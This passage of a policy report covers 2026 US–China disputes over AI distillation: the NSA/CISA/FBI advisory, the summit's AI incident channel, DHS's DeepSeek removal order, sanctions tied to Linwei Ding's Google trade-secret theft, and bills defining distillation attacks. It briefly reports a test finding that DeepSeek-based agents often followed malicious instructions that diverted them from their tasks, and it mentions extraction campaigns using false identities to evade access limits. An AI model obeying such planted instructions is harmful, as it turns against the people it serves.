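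The companies can fairly say that distillers accept a contract and then break it, often under a false name, while OpenAI had no contract with the people whose web pages it used. But distillers generally paid for the answers they took, and most of the people who wrote those pages were paid nothing.

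## The US–China talks and the Washington summit of September 2026

Chinese President Xi Jinping arrived in Washington on 23 September 2026, fifteen days after the NSA, CISA and FBI published the advisory. The two governments agreed to continue a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi had already agreed to the dialogue in May, before the advisory, and the advisory did not stop it. Neither government mentioned distillation in what it published about AI after the talks.

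### A dialogue older than the advisory

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 May. The following week, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that they had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*.

The two countries had held AI talks once before, in Geneva in 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a specialist channel for managing risk. China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks. In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led for the US. He was also negotiating over tariffs, so he had a trade truce to protect while discussing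 AI with Beijing.

In July, the White House suggested that distillation would come up when the presidents next met. A reporter asked press secretary Karoline Leavitt about it the day after Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of distilling Claude Fable. According to Prokerala's *China AI theft may feature in Trump-Xi talks* (2026), she replied that she "would imagine this would be something that's of high importance to the president". This was a guess, and she declined to discuss what the US might do about distillation.

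### Why 8 September?

No US official appears to have explained why the agencies published the advisory when they did. *China hits back at U.S. claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by BNN Bloomberg, mentions the coming talks in its full headline but quotes no one on whether they were connected to the advisory.

Reuters came closest to interpreting the advisory's timing. It noted in a guide to the summit's likely disputes, published in The Straits Times as *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026), that the US had made a similar accusation in April, before Trump's visit to Beijing. Kratsios issued his memo on 23 April, 21 days before the presidents met there, and the advisory came 16 days before their September meeting.

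This apparent pattern is weak. The White House and the agencies made three prominent accusations in 2026, and the one against Moonshot came two months before any summit. Trump and Xi planned to meet four times between May and December, so about a third of the days from April to mid-December fell in the three weeks before a meeting. If officials had picked three dates at random, at least two would have fallen in those three-week periods about a quarter of the time.

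The advisory discusses Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 17 July, so the agencies cannot have finished the text before then. Three agencies may well need seven weeks to agree on a public document, and they may simply have published it when it was ready.

On 16 September the People's Daily, the party newspaper, published its main commentary on the advisory, *钟声：技术问题政治化，美国霸权老套路* (2026), under "Zhong Sheng", the pen name it uses for foreign affairs. The column complained that US restrictions were spreading from chips to computing power and now to AI models. It did not accuse Washington of timing the advisory for the summit. It repeated MOFCOM's offer of dialogue and asked Washington to meet China halfway, but ended with the ministry's threat of countermeasures.

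On the same day, Bessent said the US was open to discussing "shared risks" from AI with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, Axios). But in July he had threatened Chinese companies with sanctions over distillation.

### New York, 20 September

Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng for about eight hours on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. According to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026), an AFP report, Bessent and He Lifeng also spoke one-on-one.

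Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the US had proposed "a notification mechanism between the two countries", under which each would alert the other to an AI incident serious enough to affect national security. The officials also discussed a formal AI dialogue and how to put a new Board of Trade into operation. Bessent said they had picked up where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, Semafor).

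The Chinese delegation did not speak to reporters. Xinhua called the economic talks "candid, in-depth, and constructive" and said of AI only that the two sides had held a dialogue on "issues related to AI". Four days later, a MOFCOM spokesperson described the New York session as the "first dialogue on AI" under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The spokesperson listed several trade topics, including tariff cuts and an extension of the trade truce, but no AI topics.

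The US described a safety proposal, and China described a new item on the agenda of its trade talks. These accounts are compatible, and neither government referred to the advisory in them.

### The summit and its two texts

Sources date the summit differently because Xi's visit lasted several days. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) dates it to 24 September, when Trump received Xi at the White House. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) calls it a "three-day summit". The presidents met again on the 25th, and Xi returned to Beijing on the 26th.

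Trump and Xi publicly disagreed about how much to restrain AI. Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to keep it "exactly where it is", while Xi said that AI must always develop "under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) notes that it was the first time they had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China's State Council published its own account the next day. The table compares their passages on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side.

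| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its "establishment" |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | They agreed to set one up for "SI incidents" | They agreed to set one up for "AI incidents" |

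Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound "fake", as Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains. The White House said both sides had agreed to adopt the term, but the State Council kept writing "AI". Since the two governments differed publicly over something so harmless, their accounts are a poor guide to what they said privately about distillation.

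The two texts are almost identical in substance and contain little detail. Both governments promised a channel without describing it. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Some people had compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone".

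Bessent described it as a way to report AI incidents that affect national security, and both sides seem to have had accidents and loss of control in mind. His description might also cover a large distillation campaign, since the NSA had treated such campaigns as a security matter, but nobody is on record suggesting this.

Observers thought the AI agreement was modest but useful. Analysts cited in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) thought the new dialogue might be the most important result of the visit. The White House's other announcements included Chinese purchases of American coal, lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and two pandas for a US zoo, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

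### The dialogue after the summit

On 28 September, The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported Beijing's approval of the arrangement. In October the two governments discussed making AI cooperation an outcome of the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, according to people cited in The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

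According to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), published on 11 November, Bessent said at a dinner in New York that he hoped the APEC talks in Shenzhen would lead the US and China to build a channel for notifying each other of risks and to compare their methods of testing large models. Distillation was not among the topics reported. His wording suggests that the incident channel was not yet working, almost seven weeks after the White House had announced it.

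Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on basic AI safeguards. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump also told the assembled leaders that the US opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

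Whether the dialogue has met again depends on what counts as a session. When the White House announced the "next exchange", the South Korean news agency Yonhap took this to mean the presidents' meeting in November. On that reading, the Shenzhen talks were the next exchange. But if the two governments meant a separate meeting of officials, like the one in New York, none had been reported by early December. On 24 November, an opinion article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still carried a caption describing the next session as planned for that month. Abiri proposed that the session discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

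### Was distillation raised?

The public record does not show that anyone raised distillation at any of these meetings. Leavitt had expected it to matter to Trump, and Reuters had listed it among the unresolved disputes before the summit. But the published accounts of the New York talks and the summit's AI agreement do not mention it, and neither does the fullest account of Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen.

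This is weak evidence that distillation never came up. Bessent and He met for hours, partly in private, and governments often leave an unresolved complaint out of a statement meant to show progress. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, had not come up between the presidents, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent is not reported to have said the same about distillation.

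The silence shows that neither side obtained a commitment it wanted to announce. Beijing did not promise to restrain the six companies, nor did Washington agree not to act against them.

### Protecting the truce or applying pressure

One explanation is that the administration kept distillation apart from the talks to protect the trade truce. Several facts support it:

- The agencies imposed no penalties, and the US had reportedly held back from blacklisting DeepSeek in June.
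- Bessent moved from threatening sanctions in July to offering to discuss shared risks in September.
- The truce was worth protecting. Former deputy secretary of state Kurt Campbell told AFP before the summit that a truce was "one of the only things we can hope for in the short term", and US officials also wanted to keep Chinese rare earths and critical minerals flowing to American manufacturers.
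- The removal order against DeepSeek came in October, after Xi had gone home.

This explanation has a serious weakness, because the safest way to protect the truce would have been to publish the advisory after the visit. The administration also did not always avoid provoking Beijing just before a summit. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The meeting went ahead, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described hand-holding and a brief hug.

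The opposite explanation is that the administration used the advisory to pressure Beijing before the talks. The April memo also preceded a summit, Leavitt had said in July that the subject would be important, and the threat of sanctions was already public. An accusation from three security agencies would have given Bessent something to bargain with without committing the US to anything.

But pressure usually comes with a demand, and there are no reports of a US official making one. The agencies addressed their recommendations to American companies and asked nothing of Beijing. Bessent's description of the New York talks covered notifications and trade. He may have demanded an end to distillation in private, but neither government has announced any Chinese concession.

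Separation fits the conduct of the talks better than the other explanation, though it cannot explain the date of the advisory. Both explanations also depend on the administration having acted as one. Bessent's Treasury ran the negotiations, while the NSA, CISA and the FBI wrote the advisory. In November, Bessent also had to play down differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. The agencies may have published the advisory on their own schedule and left the negotiators to work around it. This explanation also lacks direct evidence, but it does not require a hidden plan.

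## The October 2026 measures: the DeepSeek removal order and the trade-secret sanctions

On Monday 19 October 2026, a little over three weeks after Xi left Washington, two US measures against Chinese AI businesses became public. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, had ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. The State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities over trade secrets stolen from Google. The advisory cannot have caused the DeepSeek order, because DHS had issued it by July. There is also no sign that the advisory caused the sanctions, which grew out of a 2024 criminal case.

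### The law and the council behind the DeepSeek order

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law lets the government make a single decision about a risky technology supplier that applies to many agencies. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) notes that each agency had previously used its own discretion over models like DeepSeek's.

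The process starts with the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency group chaired by a senior official from the White House Office of Management and Budget. According to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, the council can recommend that the government exclude or remove technology it considers an unacceptable threat. The supplier has 30 days to respond to a recommendation. The Homeland Security Secretary can then issue an order for civilian agencies, the Defense Secretary for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

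A supplier can challenge such an order before the federal appeals court in Washington, but in September that court sided with the government and backed the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* called the court's reading of the 2018 law broad. The government has now used that law against both DeepSeek and Anthropic, one of the companies that accuse DeepSeek of distillation.

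By law, the NSA, CISA and the FBI take part in the council through their parent departments. Some officials may have worked on both the DeepSeek recommendation and the advisory. If so, the two documents would have a common origin, without either having led to the other.

### What agencies have to do

Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) quotes the official notice, which requires civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to take those companies' products off approved product lists and government e-commerce sites. Agencies must also remove any such products they already have "immediately after the issuance of the Order, or seek an Exception". Both requirements also cover "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

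The order exempts these agencies' national security systems and their systems for the most tightly restricted intelligence. Other rules cover some of these systems. A December 2025 law had already banned the DeepSeek app from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors run, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. DHS's order does not affect private businesses or individuals, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), so an American company can still use DeepSeek for its own work.

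An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product must give CISA a written "compelling justification", such as being unable to perform a critical function without it, and describe any other way of reducing the risk. The deadline is unclear. Bot Mutiny quotes the order as allowing requests "within 60 days of the issuance of this order", whereas Johnson took it to require 60 days' advance notice. If the 60 days ran from the date on the order, 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the notice appeared in the Federal Register. Agencies presumably received the order when DHS issued it, but a contractor who first learned of it in October would have been too late to ask an agency to apply.

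Until agencies remove the products, DHS encourages them to watch the traffic entering and leaving their networks, keep better logs and flag unusual activity. Johnson read this as a precaution in case DeepSeek's software had already compromised a network.

### Data security, not distillation

Mullin's case against DeepSeek is about what might happen to government data:

- DeepSeek keeps its servers in China, where the law gives the security services wide powers to obtain data from private companies.
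- Services that DeepSeek hosts collect personal information when a user opens an account, and may track the user's device.
- Employees or contractors may type sensitive information into a prompt, which could give Beijing "actionable intelligence" on Americans or government programmes.
- The models themselves may contain malware or other security flaws, and researchers had found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

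Neither Bot Mutiny nor Johnson lists distillation among the reasons for the order, though Johnson mentioned the distillation accusations as background. DHS may well have known of them, because its footnotes cite a report by a House select committee. The select committee on China published a report on DeepSeek in April 2025, in which it accused the company of unlawful distillation and of sending Americans' data to China. If that is the report DHS cited, DHS used the part about data and left out the distillation accusation.

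The 2018 law gave DHS good reason to do so. It defines supply-chain risk as the danger that someone will sabotage a product, extract data through it or otherwise tamper with it to spy on users or disrupt their work. How a company obtained its training examples has little to do with that danger. If DeepSeek hosted a model trained without any answers from Claude, users' prompts would still go to China.

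These worries also predated the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory by at least 19 months. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 because of its data collection and the risk of leaks, according to The Korea Times.

### An order older than the advisory

EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) reported that the order's cover gives 24 July as its original release date, but Johnson dated Mullin's letter to 26 June. Mullin may have signed it in June and released it in July. The difference hardly matters here because even the later date is 46 days before the advisory.

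The July quarrel over Kimi K3 is also unlikely to have prompted the order. On 22 July, two days before the order's date, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable, but the council must have made its recommendation earlier. Johnson also noted that DeepSeek is the only Chinese AI company the order names.

The advisory could still have affected when DHS made the order public, 87 days after the order's release date. DHS has not explained the delay. The advisory may have made a public announcement easier to defend, or officials may have waited until Xi had gone home. They may also have wanted to deal with agencies' requests for exceptions first, and the 60 days ended the day before Xi arrived. The paperwork may also have been slow. No direct evidence supports any of these explanations. The order's content was the same in July as in October.

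### Finding DeepSeek inside other products

Removing the DeepSeek app from an office computer is easy, but *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar article, described products from other companies as "a major tracking challenge". DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so a software company can build a model into its product without telling the customer or having any further contact with DeepSeek.

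| How a product uses DeepSeek | Do prompts reach China? | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| It is DeepSeek's own app or website | Yes | The agency's network logs |
| The vendor's software sends requests to DeepSeek's API | Yes, often through the vendor's servers | The vendor's disclosure |
| The vendor runs a copy of a DeepSeek model on US servers | Not normally | The vendor's disclosure, or an inspection of the model files |
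| The vendor uses another model, trained on DeepSeek's answers | No | The developer's training records |

The monitoring that DHS recommends mainly helps with the first row of the table. For the other rows, agencies will probably have to rely on what vendors tell them. Procurement rules that took effect in December 2023 required federal contractors to check a government website for new exclusion orders at least every three months, and to report any banned product they found in their work for the government. But contractors only had to search information they already had, and did not need to commission an audit. A vendor that buys an AI feature from another company may not know which model runs it.

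The last row might cover some American models. Nvidia and Microsoft have openly trained models on answers from DeepSeek's R1, and DeepSeek has released versions of Meta's Llama that it fine-tuned on R1's answers. Whether any of these are products "developed using DeepSeek implementations" depends on what DHS means by "implementations", which the published accounts of the order do not define. On a broad reading, agencies might have to remove Nvidia's model because Nvidia distilled a Chinese one, though DHS probably did not intend this. A narrower reading, limited to products that contain or connect to a DeepSeek model, would fit the stated risks better.

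Even the narrower reading covers products to which most of the data concerns do not apply. A copy of R1 on an American server does not need to send anything to China, so the case for removing it depends on flaws in the models themselves. There is some evidence of such flaws. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reported that software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average about 12 times as likely as agents built on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from their task. This weakness is not evidence of hidden malware, and an agency could reduce the risk by limiting what the agent is allowed to do. CISA can consider that kind of alternative in a request for an exception.

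### Linwei Ding and the Google files

The State Department's sanctions concern Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google software engineer. Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential files from Google's network to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to trial evidence summarized by China Money Network (2026). The files described chips and systems that Google uses for AI computing.

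In 2023, while still working at Google, Ding founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prokerala's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that he also applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm with a start-up programme, and that the firm gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned from Google, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer. US authorities arrested him in March 2024.

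On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August the judge acquitted him of the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that he intended to benefit the Chinese government, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and he received a 12-month prison sentence. The Justice Department is appealing to reinstate the espionage verdicts, as ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

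Ding, an employee, took internal documents about how to build and run computing systems. This was not distillation, because he did not collect a model's answers as a customer could, and the files would not have given him any training examples.

### What PAIPA requires

The State Department acted under U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), or PAIPA, which President Biden signed on 5 January 2023. PAIPA requires the president to report to four congressional committees at least once a year, naming foreign persons connected with significant theft of Americans' trade secrets. The theft must have happened on or after the day the law took effect, and it must have contributed materially to, or be reasonably likely to result in, a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability.

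The law sets out four grounds for naming someone. The State Department used three of them on 19 October:

| Ground in the law | Entity sanctioned | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly engaged in the theft or benefited from it | Shanghai Zhisuan Technology | Ding's company |
| Gave the theft significant support, such as money | Qiji Chuangtan Beijing Investment Management (MiraclePlus) | Provided the seed money |
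| Owned or controlled by someone in the first two groups, or acted for them | MiraclePlus's Phase I and Phase II funds; Zhiyuan Enterprise Management Center | MiraclePlus manages the funds, and Phase I owns Zhiyuan |
| Chief executive or director of an entity in the first two groups | None | – |

Ding's acquittal on the espionage counts was no obstacle to the sanctions, because the law lets the president name someone without a court's verdict and does not require that the thief meant to help a foreign government. The dates mattered more, because some of Ding's copying took place in 2022, before the law existed. The State Department therefore specified that the theft from which Zhisuan benefited "occurred on or after January 5, 2023".

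The standard for sanctioning supporters is low. Only the first ground for sanctions includes the word "knowingly", and it also covers people who should have known. The State Department could therefore sanction MiraclePlus for its investment without showing that the firm knew about Google's files. EconoTimes wrote that the finding does not establish that MiraclePlus itself took the files.

Ding is not on the list, although he ran Zhisuan. This may be because the law applies to foreign persons and counts "any person in the United States" as a US person. MiraclePlus's chief executive and directors are also missing, and there are no reports of the State Department explaining why. The president can waive sanctions in the national interest, and must then give the committees the reasons within 15 days.

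### What the sanctions forbid

Once the president has named a foreign company, he must impose at least five sanctions from a menu of twelve, unless he waives them. The menu includes the Commerce Department's Entity List, a ban on selling to the US government and visa bans for senior managers. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US financial sanctions, published the choices in OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). Its entries for the two funds and Zhiyuan list exactly five:

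1. A freeze on property under US jurisdiction and a ban on transactions with the entity, except imports of goods.
2. A ban on US banks lending it more than $10 million in any 12 months, with an exception for humanitarian work.
3. A ban on foreign-exchange transactions under US jurisdiction.
4. A ban on bank transfers and payments under US jurisdiction.
5. A ban on Americans buying significant amounts of its shares or debt.

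The freeze makes most of the other four redundant in practice, because a US bank that may not deal with a company already cannot lend it $11 million. China Money Network described the list that OFAC used as "non-blocking", meaning that it does not freeze property, which is true of many entries on the list but not of these. The exception for goods comes from PAIPA, which does not let the president restrict their import.

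The sanctions' effect depends on how much business the entities do in dollars or with Americans. OFAC lists the two funds' aliases as "Miracle Plus RMB Fund" I and II, which suggests that they invest in Chinese currency and seldom need a US bank. MiraclePlus itself probably has more to lose, since American investors and business partners now have to avoid it. The start-ups it has backed are mostly safe from an automatic freeze, because OFAC normally extends a freeze only to companies at least half owned by sanctioned entities, and a seed investor usually takes a much smaller stake.

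OFAC gave people three months, until 19 January 2027, to wind down their dealings with MiraclePlus, its three affiliates and certain companies they own. This permission does not cover Ding's company, Zhisuan, so Americans had to stop dealing with it at once.

None of the six companies in the advisory is on the list. The State Department referred to investigations by the Justice Department and the FBI, and its published reasons concern Ding's theft and do not mention distillation. The FBI also helped write the advisory, but by then it had been pursuing Ding for more than two years. The sanctions came 41 days after the advisory, and an administration already complaining about Chinese conduct in AI may have been more willing to use a law like PAIPA. But the end of Ding's trial explains the timing at least as well, since the judge had decided the espionage question only 60 days before the sanctions.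 The case did not test whether PAIPA could also apply to distillation.

### Beijing's reply to both measures

MOFCOM responded to both measures in one statement on 20 October. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called the removal order "a typical act of overstretching the concept of national security" and demanded that Washington revoke it. The spokesperson also opposed the sanctions and referred to trade-secret theft as a "so-called issue". In the Associated Press translation carried by ABC News, the ministry said that China's achievements in AI had "nothing to do with" stealing trade secrets.

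Xinhua described the order as telling agencies to stop using AI products and services "from Chinese companies", which makes it sound much broader than it is. DHS named only DeepSeek and its affiliates, and the order itself does not stop agencies from buying from Alibaba or Moonshot. The plural supports MOFCOM's argument that Washington is suppressing a whole industry. It also draws attention away from the complaint about where DeepSeek stores its users' data, which the spokesperson did not address in Xinhua's report.

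The spokesperson said instead that Chinese AI companies had always obeyed the laws of the countries where they operate. But in April 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had transferred users' data, in some cases including their prompts, to companies in China and the United States without consent. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry also accused Washington of overstretching national security, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Bot Mutiny. Neither that report nor the official notice included a statement from DeepSeek.

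On 9 September MOFCOM had threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI companies, but its October statement did not accuse Washington of doing so. As Xinhua reported it, the statement referred to national security and trade secrets, the grounds the US government had given, and did not mention distillation or the advisory. MOFCOM promised "all necessary measures", the wording it had used in July, but announced none. It also urged the US to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue, so it was evidently unwilling to give up the talks over a procurement ban and sanctions on five little-known entities.

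### China's export registration list

China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) had announced on Friday 16 October that it would add 40 items in AI, biotechnology and solar power to a list of products that exporters must register before sending abroad, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*. Registration lets the government see who is exporting what, and is generally a lighter requirement than a licence, which officials can refuse.

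Law360's summary of the announcement does not mention any US measure, and Xinhua's report of the October statement does not mention the list. The announcement came three days before the DeepSeek order and the sanctions became public, so it was not a response to them unless Beijing had advance notice. It could have been a delayed response to the advisory, issued 38 days earlier, but solar power and biotechnology would be odd choices for a reply to an accusation about language models.

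Beijing also tends to be open about retaliation, since a countermeasure only creates pressure if its target recognizes it. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, MOFCOM banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and named the country in the announcement. The October list looks more like routine export policy.

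## Statements and bills from lawmakers and other officials

Members of Congress had proposed penalties for distillation months before the advisory. The only distillation bill known to have followed it, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would offer companies voluntary guidance and impose no penalties. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

### What US officials said

When the advisory came out, Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, urged AI companies to act at once against campaigns that "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies", according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. His stated worry, that Chinese companies would catch up, is a commercial concern as much as a security one.

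Trump and Kratsios do not seem to have commented publicly on the advisory, although Kratsios had made similar accusations in April and July. Xi's visit, then two weeks away, may have been a reason to say little. There is also no known congressional hearing on the advisory. Witnesses had discussed distillation before House and Senate committees earlier in the year, and Congress had little time for new hearings before the midterm elections on 3 November.

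The most substantial response from Congress came on 20 November, 73 days after the advisory. Two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar of the House select committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee, published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and received classified briefings. The House Select Committee on China's press release *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) confirms that the investigation began in April, so the report is not a consequence of the advisory, though the chairmen named the advisory as one of their sources.

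In the foreword to the report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen stated that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap". This was a more confident claim than the three agencies had made. The agencies had accused six companies and judged only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026), published on the day of the advisory, had also attributed the companies' alleged actions to China in its headline. One of the five findings in the committee's report is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The report has a classified annex, which may contain better evidence for this than the public record does.

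The chairmen were more worried about dependence than about distillation. They compared Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small US carriers kept buying that equipment because it was cheap and worked, until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. They argued that a model could be harder to remove because a developer can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Of the roughly twelve pages of recommendations, about five cover sharing threat information and strengthening defences, and about one covers "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction".

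The chairmen also described a series of breaches at South Korean banks in September and October. They cited public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The breaches are a good example of the danger of capable models that anyone can download, but they reveal little about distillation, since the danger would be the same if DeepSeek had developed all the model's skills itself.

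### No allied signatures

The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that distillation called for a response from the US government, private industry and "allied nations", but only they signed the advisory. Agencies from twelve other countries had co-signed CISA's August 2025 warning about Chinese hackers in telecommunications networks. No allied government is known to have endorsed, repeated or questioned the September accusations, although the State Department had told its diplomats in April to warn their host governments about distillation.

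The agencies may not have asked allied governments to sign. Those governments may also have had less reason to sign, because nearly all the closed models on the advisory's lists belong to American companies, while businesses everywhere can use the cheap Chinese models. Signing would have meant vouching for evidence the agencies had not published.

Some of the resellers and proxy networks operate outside both China and the United States, and Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that Washington will need help from foreign partners to disrupt them.

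### The AI Cyber Defense Act

Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported on 22 October that Representatives Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, were sponsoring the AI Cyber Defense Act. The work would fall to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards that businesses mostly adopt by choice. NIST would have to:

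- define a distillation attack and separate it from the ordinary sharing of open models;
- develop voluntary standards and best practices for preventing such attacks by "entities of concern";
- set up a roundtable of government and industry to write voluntary standards for using AI to defend critical infrastructure.

An entity of concern is a foreign person or organization that is based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or that acts under the direction of a company based there. NIST's director could add others by name.

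Another bill with the same name does not concern distillation. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced this AI Cyber Defense Act (H.R. 10519) on 21 September, after a series of cyberattacks on water facilities. It would authorize $100 million for a CISA programme that gives operators of critical infrastructure free access to frontier models (Starks, 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*).

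It is unclear whether the advisory prompted the Harrigan–Whitesides bill. The bill's text is dated 6 October, four weeks after the advisory, but neither sponsor mentioned the advisory in the remarks Johnson quoted, and both had already been working on a related bill in July. The idea of giving the task to NIST also predates the advisory. In July, the Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology policy think tank, proposed that NIST and CAISI develop standards for detecting distillation, limiting abusive use of APIs and tracing campaigns to those responsible.

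NIST could add the most by helping to trace campaigns to their source. US companies already have detection systems, and the advisory gave them a list of warning signs. But outsiders lack an agreed standard for how much evidence a company needs before it blames a campaign on Moonshot or Alibaba.

### What counts as a distillation attack?

Everyone involved accepts that some distillation is legitimate, so a definition has to separate attacks from legitimate uses. The table applies four possible tests to three cases: a secret campaign like the one Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, Nvidia's licensed use of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, and a university team's study of a commercial model's answers.

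| Test | Secret mass extraction | Licensed use of an open-weight model | Academic study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone trains a model on another model's outputs | Attack | Attack | Attack if the team trains a model |
| Someone collects a very large number of outputs | Attack | Attack | Depends on the size of the study |
| Someone breaks the provider's terms of use | Attack | Not an attack | Depends on the provider's terms |
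| Someone uses false identities or evades access limits to get training data | Attack | Not an attack | Usually not an attack |

The first test is useless because it would classify Nvidia as an attacker. The second would too, since Nvidia used millions of examples. It would also miss small campaigns, which can still yield useful training data.

The third test gives the right result for Nvidia, but under it each company can write its own definition. If a provider banned the publication of test results, a professor who published a comparison of its model with a rival's would count as an attacker. The Center for Data Innovation warned that a badly drafted law could criminalize standard academic benchmarking, the scoring of models on a common set of questions.

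The fourth test is the best of the four, and it matches what the agencies objected to most. But it would miss a company that distils slowly through one account in its own name. It could also catch security researchers, who sometimes use jailbreaks or assumed identities to find a model's flaws, because a provider cannot easily tell their purpose from their requests.

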